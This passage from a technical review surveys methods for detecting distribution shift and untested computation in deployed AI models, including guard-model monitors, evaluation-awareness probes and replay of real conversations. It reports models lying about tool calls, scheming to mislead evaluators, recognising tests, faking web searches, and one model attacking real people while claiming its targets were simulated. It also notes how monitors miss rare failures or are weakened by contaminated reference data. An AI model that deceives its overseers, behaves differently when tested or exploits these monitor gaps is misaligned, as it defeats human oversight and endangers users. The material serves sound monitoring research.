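The percentages are the shares of shifts that each combination detected. With KS tests, the classifier's outputs detected the most shifts at both sample sizes. With MMD, they detected fewer than the random autoencoder at 100 images and fewer than both alternatives at 1,000. Using only one of the tests would have been misleading about which representation is better.

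Part of the classifier outputs' advantage in KS tests may come from a smaller correction for multiple testing, since the classifier has 10 outputs and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. But the autoencoder reduces each image to 32 numbers and did about as badly as raw pixels in these tests, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

Which method detected more shifts also depended on the type of shift. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83% of adversarial shifts, and MMD on the random autoencoder detected 40%. For heavy noise, the rates were 87% and 100%. Adversarial images are the closest parallel to untested computation in this experiment, because the picture hardly changes but the classifier's response does. The comparison between methods is imperfect because they differ in both representation and test.

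Shifts that affected a small share of inputs were hard to detect here too. When only 10% of images were altered, KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of shifts with 100 images, 54% with 1,000 and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may work better in such cases. This agrees with the calculation above, where counting high scores needed far fewer inputs than averaging them if the separation was large.

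High power also has a drawback, because a powerful test can detect shifts that are harmless. The tests found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed were random samples of the same data. The handwritten sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set. The classifier's accuracy on the most unusual images indicated that this difference was harmless.

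The output probabilities in this experiment are the last thing the classifier computes, so they leave out most of what happens inside it. The next study included features from the network's inner layers.

### Model outputs and encoder features in medical imaging

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares KS tests on the diagnostic model's outputs with MMD tests on image features. The team tested shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, drawing 200 samples for each setting. Some shifts changed how common a diagnosis was, and others changed the scanner, the source of the images or the proportion of women among the patients.

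The two methods were sensitive to different changes. The output tests were much better at detecting changes in the mix of diagnoses, and the feature tests detected fewer than half of these on average. When the proportion of women in the chest X-rays changed, the output tests fired less than 5% of the time, no more often than by chance. With 250 mammography exams, the output tests detected 25% of scanner changes, while MMD on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

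The features came from several encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. One was the inner part of the diagnostic model, and the others had learned general features without labels, from either medical images or ordinary photographs. With 250 images, these general encoders detected an average of 85% of the changes in the proportion of women, and with 1,000 they detected all of them. The diagnostic model's own encoder did worse. On one set of chest X-rays, it failed to detect a fall in the proportion of women from 44% to 25%, even with large samples.

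A deployed model's internals can be less sensitive to input shifts than a separate model that reads only the input. Roschewitz and colleagues explain that a network trained for one task mostly encodes what that task requires. This is a weakness in a general shift monitor but may help when the goal is to find untested computation. If a diagnostic model barely represents a patient's sex, a change in the proportion of women may not engage any new computation, yet a general encoder would still flag it. However, finding no shift in one layer's features doesn't prove that the change has no effect on the model's computation.

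Combining the output tests with features from a general encoder gave the most consistent results. With 1,000 images, the combination detected more than 80% of nearly every type of shift, and the false alarm rate stayed around 5% on most datasets. If a developer runs two tests at the 2.5% level instead of one at 5%, each needs about 27% more inputs for the same power. This is a small increase, and worth accepting when nobody knows which kind of change will occur.

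### MOOD

Feng and colleagues made the most relevant comparison on language models. They tested whether a monitor can detect kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. Existing safety classifiers have already been trained on most known failures, so the team trained its own guard model, which labels conversations as safe or unsafe, on 85,164 conversations. They excluded seven kinds of failure from this set and used them as tests.

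The team combined the guard model with two detectors of unusual conversations. One was the perplexity of the text to a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other was Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token. The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ × S_novelty

The team chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They then set each monitor to flag 1% of safe conversations similar to those in training. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor flagged, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

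| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to mislead evaluators | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
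| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages are higher because they include an eighth set of unsafe conversations, similar to those in training. Every monitor in the table flagged about 91% of that set. On the seven unseen failures, adding Mahalanobis distance increased detection by about 7 percentage points and adding perplexity increased it by about 5. Every monitor flagged less than a tenth of the conversations with insecure code or deception about tools.

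Feng and colleagues looked into why the two detectors caught different failures. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it rises when much of the text is unusual, as in extreme flattery. A lie about a tool call may involve only a few unusual tokens, which have little effect on the average. Mahalanobis distance helped most when the activations lay far from the line along which the guard model separates safe from unsafe conversations. Activations for flattery and controlling behaviour were close to that line, so their distances were less unusual.

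The advantage of activations over text is small. The combination with Mahalanobis distance had a higher average than the one with perplexity in five of six base models, by 1.7 to 3.0 points, and a lower average in the sixth. For Gemma 2 9B, the ranking also depended on the false positive rate. At 0.5%, perplexity averaged 36.0% and Mahalanobis distance 34.9%, but at 2%, Mahalanobis distance led by 56.3% to 48.2%. The same results give both combinations 43.1% at a false positive rate of 1%, which conflicts with the 44.8% in the main results. At that rate, only about 22 of the 2,160 safe test conversations lie above each threshold, so chance could easily account for a difference of one or two points.

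Mahalanobis distance also had a much higher false alarm rate on harmless but unfamiliar text. When the team translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, the guard model combined with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data for Mahalanobis distance reduced the 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average detection rate for unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

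The 20 examples probably had such a large effect because they increased the estimated variance along the direction that separates Swahili from English, which shrinks every distance in that direction. This sensitivity to a few examples also makes the detector vulnerable to contaminated reference data. Liu and colleagues found a comparable weakness in their input test. When attack queries made up 1% of the reference traffic, detection of attack queries at 5% of live traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference traffic, the test also fired on 62.7% of normal windows.

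MOOD does not show whether a deployed model's internals are more informative than its inputs. The activations came from the guard model, which was trained to judge the safety of finished conversations, not from the model that wrote the answers. That training mattered a great deal. Mahalanobis distance calculated from the original Gemma model's final-token activations instead averaged 39.4%, hardly better than the 38.8% for the guard model alone. The perplexity score also covered the assistant's replies, so it tests the whole conversation, not only the input.

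### What internal signals add to other information

A detector can work well alone and still add little to the information a developer already has. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this for detectors of wrong answers. They built a strong detector from the model's output, then added the model's hidden states (its internal activations). This increased the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Many other studies compare hidden states only with simple alternatives, which makes internal signals look more valuable than they are.

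The same concern applies to input tests. Ganguly and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance on a separate model's text embeddings distinguished toxic from ordinary text with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance. By the earlier conversion, 0.944 corresponds to a separation of more than 2 standard deviations. An internal signal can improve on that only slightly when the novelty is obvious from the text. It can help more when the text looks ordinary, though most of the evidence for this comes from planted triggers.

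### The missing experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested real traffic for computations that a named benchmark never exercised. Several have done part of the work:

- Bohacek and colleagues listed SAE features that popular benchmarks rarely or never activate, but did not build a detector for those features in live traffic.
- *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two benchmarks with real queries, but used only the text. The distance between the benchmarks was about as large as their distance from the queries.
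- *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. It compared behaviour, not internal states.
- Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used activations to separate real conversations from benchmark prompts. In each of six models, the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7. But they measured position along a single direction, which they had derived from 16 pairs of prompts about talking to a user or an evaluator. This doesn't reveal which computations the benchmark lacks.

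Differences in format between test and deployment prompts could spoil such an experiment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that an SAE feature that seemed to distinguish the two responded to the question-and-answer layout. A detector could score well by checking whether a prompt starts with "Question:", as benchmark questions do and users' messages don't.

A research team could run the missing experiment on a model with public weights and a published SAE, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Before looking at any traffic, the team would record which SAE features a named benchmark activates and fix the list of those it doesn't. It would then put the benchmark items and a public collection of real conversations into the same format and match them for length and language.

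The hardest step is to establish which conversations use untested computation. If the team labelled them by their SAE features alone, a detector that used the same features would win simply because the labels came from those features. The team could instead remove the contribution of a feature missing from the evaluations and check whether the model's answer changes. It could then compare detectors that use the text, other layers or other internal signals. This method would still miss computations that the SAE doesn't represent, so the team should also include some conversations with planted triggers.

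The next step would be to mix the labelled conversations into ordinary ones at shares of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and give every detector the same calibration data and false alarm rate. Harmless but unfamiliar conversations, such as translations and poems, would need a separate test. The team should also check whether the model makes more mistakes on the labelled conversations than on others of similar difficulty, because even a powerful detector would be of little use if the differences it found were harmless.

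Public data would be enough for only part of this work. Estimating a power of about 80% to within 8 percentage points takes around 100 windows of traffic. With 1% novel conversations and a separation of 3, the counting test needs 1,400 conversations per window, or 140,000 in total, and the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million. With a separation of 0.5, the test on the mean would need 25 million conversations, which few groups other than the companies that run large chatbots are likely to have.

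## Finding out what an alarm means and acting on it

An alarm shows that deployment inputs differ from the reference set, but not why. Users may have moved to a new topic or language. The prompt format may have changed, or the developer may have edited the system prompt. The model may have recognised the evaluation items as a test and the real conversations as ordinary use. Or the inputs may have engaged a mechanism that the evaluation missed. Several of these can happen at once, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work.

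### Reading the flagged inputs

The developer should first compare the time of the alarm with the log of changes to the model, system prompt and tools. If a new system prompt went live that day, they can rerun a few hundred evaluation items with it. If the items' scores rise as much as those of live traffic, the new prompt probably caused the alarm. The change may still matter, because the old results came from a model with different instructions, but the developer can check the new answers from the rerun.

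If nothing changed on the developer's side, someone has to read the conversations. A reviewer could sort 50 of the highest-scoring ones and 50 ordinary ones, each from a different user, by topic, language and type of request. The reviewer shouldn't know which ones the detector flagged, because it is easy to think of a reason why any conversation is odd.

The developer can also look at which features or layers contributed most to each score. If a few features account for most of the score, the texts that activate them most strongly may share a phrase or subject. If thousands of features each contribute a little, the cause is more likely to be a broad difference in language, length or style.

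Reading the flagged conversations only suggests possible causes. Suppose most of them are tax questions written in Portuguese. They differ from an English mathematics benchmark in language, subject, tone and layout, and any of these could have raised the score.

### Matching topic and format

To separate the possible causes, the developer can change one property of the inputs at a time. They rewrite some evaluation questions as chat messages and some users' questions in the benchmark's format, then score all four combinations. The results might look like this, in standard deviations above the reference mean:

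| | Benchmark format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation questions** | 0 | 2.4 |
| **Users' questions** | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Changing the format adds 2.4 in both rows and changing the questions adds 0.6 in both columns, so format explains four fifths of the difference. If only the bottom right cell were high, the alarm would depend on the combination of format and questions, and the developer should look for a mechanism that is active only when both change. Translating inputs can separate the effect of language from that of subject in the same way. Because rewriting an input can itself affect its score, the developer should also paraphrase some inputs without changing their format or language and check that their scores stay the same.

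Format can explain much of an apparent difference between evaluations and real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* describes a test in which models had to tell the two apart. Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. Its AUROC fell to 0.508 on 5,733 prompts in which evaluations and real use each appeared in both benchmark and non-benchmark formats, because it called nearly everything in benchmark format a test. The best of the 32 models tested on this dataset reached only 0.622.

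In longer conversations, the developer should also match on which model wrote the earlier replies. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether transcripts of real use came from evaluations. The identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgments, mostly because of its style rather than what users had asked it to do.

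### Intervening on a suspected feature

If a feature still differs after matching, the developer can test whether it affects the model's answers. Let h be the activations, v̂ the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and m the average of h · v̂ over the reference set. The edit

h′ = h + (m − h · v̂) v̂

moves an input to the reference average along that direction and leaves the rest of its activations alone. The developer generates several answers to each flagged input with and without the edit. If harmful answers become rare with the edit, the feature probably helps cause them. An edit of the same size along random directions shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, and a set of ordinary questions shows whether the edit damages its general ability.

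The developer also has to find the direction on one set of inputs and test it on another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a search for a direction that predicts whether a model will give in when a user disputes its answer. A direction found from 52 conversations, with about 30 times as many activation dimensions, reached an AUROC of 0.814 on those same conversations. With so many dimensions, the same method could also have separated the conversations by arbitrary labels. In the full study, the AUROC on held-out questions was at most 0.58 in both models. A developer with 50 flagged conversations could easily mistake this kind of overfitting for a real signal.

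### Testing behaviour on the flagged inputs

Whatever the cause, the developer needs to know whether the model behaves acceptably on these inputs. They can have graders score the answers in flagged conversations together with answers in unflagged ones on similar topics, again without telling the graders which are which. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 6% with 80% power at the 5% level, they would need about 300 conversations in each group.

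If failures are more common in the flagged group, the evaluation missed something important. If failures are equally common in both groups, the evaluation may still have missed a problem, but the unusual computation probably isn't the cause. If neither group has any failures, the change appears benign so far, though with no failures in 300 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

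### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal or stated recognition that it is probably being tested. It is a special problem for detection because it could make all real traffic differ from the entire reference set in the same way. Adding more benchmark questions would not help if the model recognises those as tests too, and recalibrating on live traffic would only stop the alarm without addressing its cause.

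Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this recognition in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote pairs of prompts with opposite answers to questions such as whether the model knew it was undergoing an evaluation. They used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction, and scored each new prompt by the average position of its tokens' activations along that direction. Repeating this with several datasets at all 80 layers gave them 480 probes.

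The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.829 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) that describe either testing or deployment. The probe that generalised best to other data reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.598 for a count of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best layers, so these scores are probably slightly too high.

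They then applied the second probe to four collections of prompts that test for deception. It classified as test-like all of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of those involving role play, and 37% of those in a fourth collection of short, fairly realistic situations. A reference set made of the first three collections would therefore contain few inputs that the model represents as real use.

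Later studies found similar signals in many open models. Heidari and colleagues tested six models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, and the AUROC at each model's best layer was above 0.7. In the two Olmo models, the signal was present before any training as an assistant, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probes built by the method of Nguyen and colleagues reached an AUROC of up to 0.860, in Llama 3.2 1B. A different kind of probe, trained on the original wording of SAD questions, scored at least 0.98 on reworded versions of questions it had not seen. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports 0.81, compared with about 0.48 for random directions. All of these teams except Heidari and colleagues relied on SAD for their main probe results, so their results are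 less independent than they look.

The signal's strength and location can both change with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models from three families. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer for detecting the signal was near the end of the network in most of the small models, but among the first few layers in the two largest. A monitor that reads a fixed layer could therefore lose the signal when the developer switches to a larger version of the same model.

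### Format in small models, context in larger ones

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as evaluations or real use and explain why. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details such as invented website names. In models of about 12 billion parameters, around 60% did, and about 35% concerned the apparent purpose of the prompt or a memory of known benchmarks.

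A model's explanation may not match its actual computation, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This result supports the same conclusion, though only for one pair of models.

For monitoring, matching the format may therefore remove most of the difference in a small model, but a larger one may still detect that a scenario is contrived. The results of the study's interventions are consistent with this. Rewriting prompts to remove test-like wording led the models to reclassify them as real use 48% of the time. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, did so 27% of the time and was most effective in the two largest models. Combining the two raised the rate to about 70%. The study measured only how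 the models labelled the prompts, so it doesn't show whether they also behaved more as they do in deployment.

### Why recognition need not change behaviour

A probe can find information that the model never uses for the behaviour in question. Suppose f measures how strongly the model tends to refuse a request, and real use shifts the activations by a distance δ along the direction v̂. For a small shift, the change in f is approximately

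Δf ≈ δ (v̂ · ∇f)

where ∇f is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases refusal fastest. If the two directions are perpendicular, a probe can read the shift perfectly and refusals stay the same. Two random directions among 4,096 activations are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/64, so there is no reason to expect an effect just because a direction separates two groups.

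In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steering a single layer changed three models' ability to tell tests from real use by at most 0.017 in AUROC. But steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once changed the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, and random directions did not reproduce the effect. So if steering one layer doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal.

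The model became safer when the team steered it towards "deployment" and less safe when they steered it towards "evaluation", the opposite of what people usually fear. Wording also had unexpected effects. 35 models complied with an average of 18.0% of harmful requests. Telling them that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%, so a developer can't assume that a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

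Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the feature's description. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the best SAE feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%. Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5%, even though the model did respond to information about deployment: adding a sentence to the prompt about being deployed recovered 83%.

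### Stated awareness in frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

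The 96% figure means nearly all of the model's behaviour in that test came from runs in which it had raised the possibility that it was being tested. The model may have raised the possibility without believing it or acting on it. A low figure would not be very reassuring either, because AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

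Internal signals don't yet fill this gap. Heidari and colleagues found that at least 93.9% of each model's replies stated no awareness of being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and stated awareness was always below 0.19, about the same as for random directions. Steering towards "evaluation" made the models mention tests more often, so the direction can influence what they write even though it doesn't predict when they will state awareness.

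Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked this awareness to a specific choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

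A developer could measure the effect with pairs of prompts that make the same request. One version keeps the signs of a test, and the other is edited until its probe score falls within the range of real conversations. If the model fails on 1% of both versions, its recognition of the test probably matters little for this behaviour. If it fails on 1% of the recognisable versions and 5% of the edited ones, the evaluation has understated the risk. The developer can also apply the edit described earlier to the awareness direction and recalculate the anomaly scores. If live traffic still stands out, there may be another cause, although a single direction may not capture all of the model's awareness.

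Bad behaviour remains important evidence even when the model recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently when it thinks the consequences are real.

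### Adding flagged traffic to the evaluation

After reviewing the flagged conversations and testing the model on them, the developer can add the acceptable ones to the reference set. A few examples may be enough to stop similar alarms, as with the Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' study. The developer should therefore leave out conversations that nobody has tested, and keep those on which the model failed in a separate set for checking future versions of the model.

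Flagged conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, so their failure rate needs weighting. If the detector flags a share π of traffic, the overall failure rate is

r = π r_flagged + (1 − π) r_unflagged

Suppose the detector flags 1% of conversations, and the model fails on 8% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.08% + 0.099%, or about 0.18%. The flagged 1% then accounts for nearly half of all failures, which is a good reason to concentrate further testing there.

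### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can also make the evaluation resemble real use from the start. In July 2026, OpenAI described a way to do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team randomly samples user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds. After release, the team runs the same grading model on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

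The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method that used prompts that had caused problems before. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

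The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one.

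The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in traffic. Most of the largest errors remained, so differences between the simulation and the real service had caused them. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

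Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests and 0.018% of production conversations. On these two measures and a third, replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production conversations.

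In that comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model normally continues conversations containing an older model's replies. Li and colleagues found in the EvalDetectBench experiments that the identity of the original model still affected how test-like a transcript seemed, even after a model had regenerated the last nine messages. The effect may be smaller between successive models from the same developer.

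Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on files and services that may have changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal coding sessions, the OpenAI team had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, after the team gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

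Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, but the average prediction was then off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. Replaying either source misses problems that arise only when users start doing something new. The production data also left out business and API traffic and conversations with attached files.

Replay can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million has about a 10% chance of including it. The OpenAI team suggests replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause problems and then correcting for the uneven sample. A detector of untested computation could help choose those conversations, although nobody appears to have tried this.

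Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and a detector that flags 1% of traffic catches 45% of these failures. Replaying 10,000 random conversations would produce 0.1 failures on average, and replaying 10,000 flagged ones would produce 4.5. The developer could also record the new model's activations during the replay, to have a reference set ready before release. The other 55% of failures would be as hard to find as before, so some of the replayed conversations should still come from unflagged traffic.

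## What detection can support in a safety claim

A developer with a good evaluation and a quiet detector would like to argue as follows:

1. The model behaved acceptably on the evaluation inputs.
2. Deployment inputs engage the same computation.
3. The same computation leads to equally acceptable behaviour.
4. The model therefore behaves acceptably in deployment.

Detection could form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It would let the developer extend test results to millions of conversations that nobody has graded.

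The argument is sensitive to small amounts of untested computation. Suppose the model had no failures on 10,000 independent evaluation items, which limits its failure rate on such items to 0.03%. If a share u of deployment traffic uses untested computation, the evaluation puts no limit on failures there, and the overall failure rate could be as high as

u + (1 − u) × 0.03%

If u is 1%, the limit is just over 1%, which is more than 30 times the limit from the tests. To claim a limit of 0.1%, the developer would have to show that u is below 0.07%. Even a detector that separates novel inputs by 3 standard deviations would need about 230,000 inputs for an 80% chance of detecting a share that small.

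### The same computation can have different results

The same prompt can produce different answers because language models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, an evaluation that samples one answer to it will miss the failure 99 times out of 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model in only about half of its samples.

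The right answer can also change while the computation stays the same. A model may give the recommended dose of a drug correctly during the evaluation. If the guidelines later change, it will process the same question in the same way and give an answer that is now wrong. The effects of an agent's actions also depend on the setting. A command that empties a folder of temporary files does no damage in a test environment, but it could destroy customers' data on a live server that stores the data in a folder with the same name.

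A change in the inputs or the computation does not imply harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on models that make predictions from tables of data. In one income dataset, the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and MMD, fired on nearly every batch.

### What a quiet detector is worth

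*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* offers a way to weigh a test that finds nothing, and the same calculation works for a detector. Let q₁ be the chance of an alarm when the mechanism of concern is active in the traffic, and q₀ the chance of an alarm when it isn't. Silence then multiplies the odds that the mechanism is active by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the developer initially estimates a 10% chance that the traffic contains a hidden trigger. If a test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate raises no alarm, that estimate falls to 2.3%. If the test has only 10% power, the estimate falls to 9.5%, so the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence that the trigger is absent.

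High power isn't enough if the detector also fires often on ordinary traffic. With power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, silence divides the odds by 9. With the same power and a false alarm rate of 85%, it divides them by only 1.5.

Power also has to be reported separately for each mechanism, because an average can hide differences between them. Feng and colleagues' combination of a guard model and Mahalanobis distance caught most attempts to control the user but almost none of the insecure code. If that monitor does not flag a conversation, the odds that the conversation contains an attempt to control the user fall by a factor of about 8, but the odds of insecure code hardly change.

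How much evidence the developer needs depends on the stakes. If an unsafe deployment would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and deployment initially seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the evidence has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. A single test with a 5% false alarm rate that raises no alarm could do this only if its power exceeded 99%.

To measure power, the developer needs a positive control, such as a copy of the model with a planted mechanism of the relevant kind. The paper on red-team evaluations notes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Even a reported success rate may overstate how well the test works on a mechanism that arose naturally, or on a model that recognises the test.

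Months without an alarm are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the detector cannot detect a mechanism at all, perhaps because the mechanism doesn't affect the layer it reads. Otherwise, the detector has an independent 80% chance of detecting it each week. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of no alarm despite an active mechanism is 60% after one week and 50.1% after four, and it never falls below 50%. Even a year without an alarm can therefore at most halve the odds that the mechanism is active. A second detector that reads something else would add more evidence than another year of the first.

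### Features that discard what is new

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that many detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, or how uncertain the model is about its answer, and neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

They demonstrated the problem by training an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to recognise with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The classifier had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

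Larger models reduce this problem slowly. To estimate the best that any detector could do with a model's features, the team trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC on a difficult set of images.

A detector's performance also depends on which features it uses. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated one collection of unfamiliar images from familiar ones raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one model, the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

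Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it contains several objects, and it can label an unfamiliar texture with confidence. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The scores did worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepting over 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

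The objection applies differently when the developer is looking for untested computation. If the classifier processes a dog just as it processes a cat, the computation is familiar and the detector should not flag it. The classifier's answer is still wrong, so the example undermines the assumption that familiar computation leads to acceptable behaviour. An input test with a general image encoder could detect the dogs, which is a good reason to use both kinds of detector.

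A developer with a batch of deployment traffic can partly solve the problem of choosing directions by running a classifier two-sample test on the activations. Li and colleagues consider detectors that have never seen unfamiliar data, but this classifier learns which directions matter from the traffic itself, provided that enough of it is novel. The problem remains when novel inputs are rare.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, using features from the last layer before the classification. A language model has to predict many kinds of text, so it probably discards less information than a classifier with three labels does. Its earlier layers may also retain differences that later layers lose.

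### What a monitor can't learn without labels

Nguyen and colleagues identify a further limit, which applies to input tests and internal signals alike. Let w(x) be how many times as common an input x is in deployment as in the reference data, and let e(x) be 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. If the right answers have not changed, then

change in error rate = E_ref[ (w(x) − 1) × e(x) ]

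where E_ref is the average over the reference data. Inputs that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much their frequency changes. The accuracy falls only if the shift brings more of the inputs on which the model makes mistakes.

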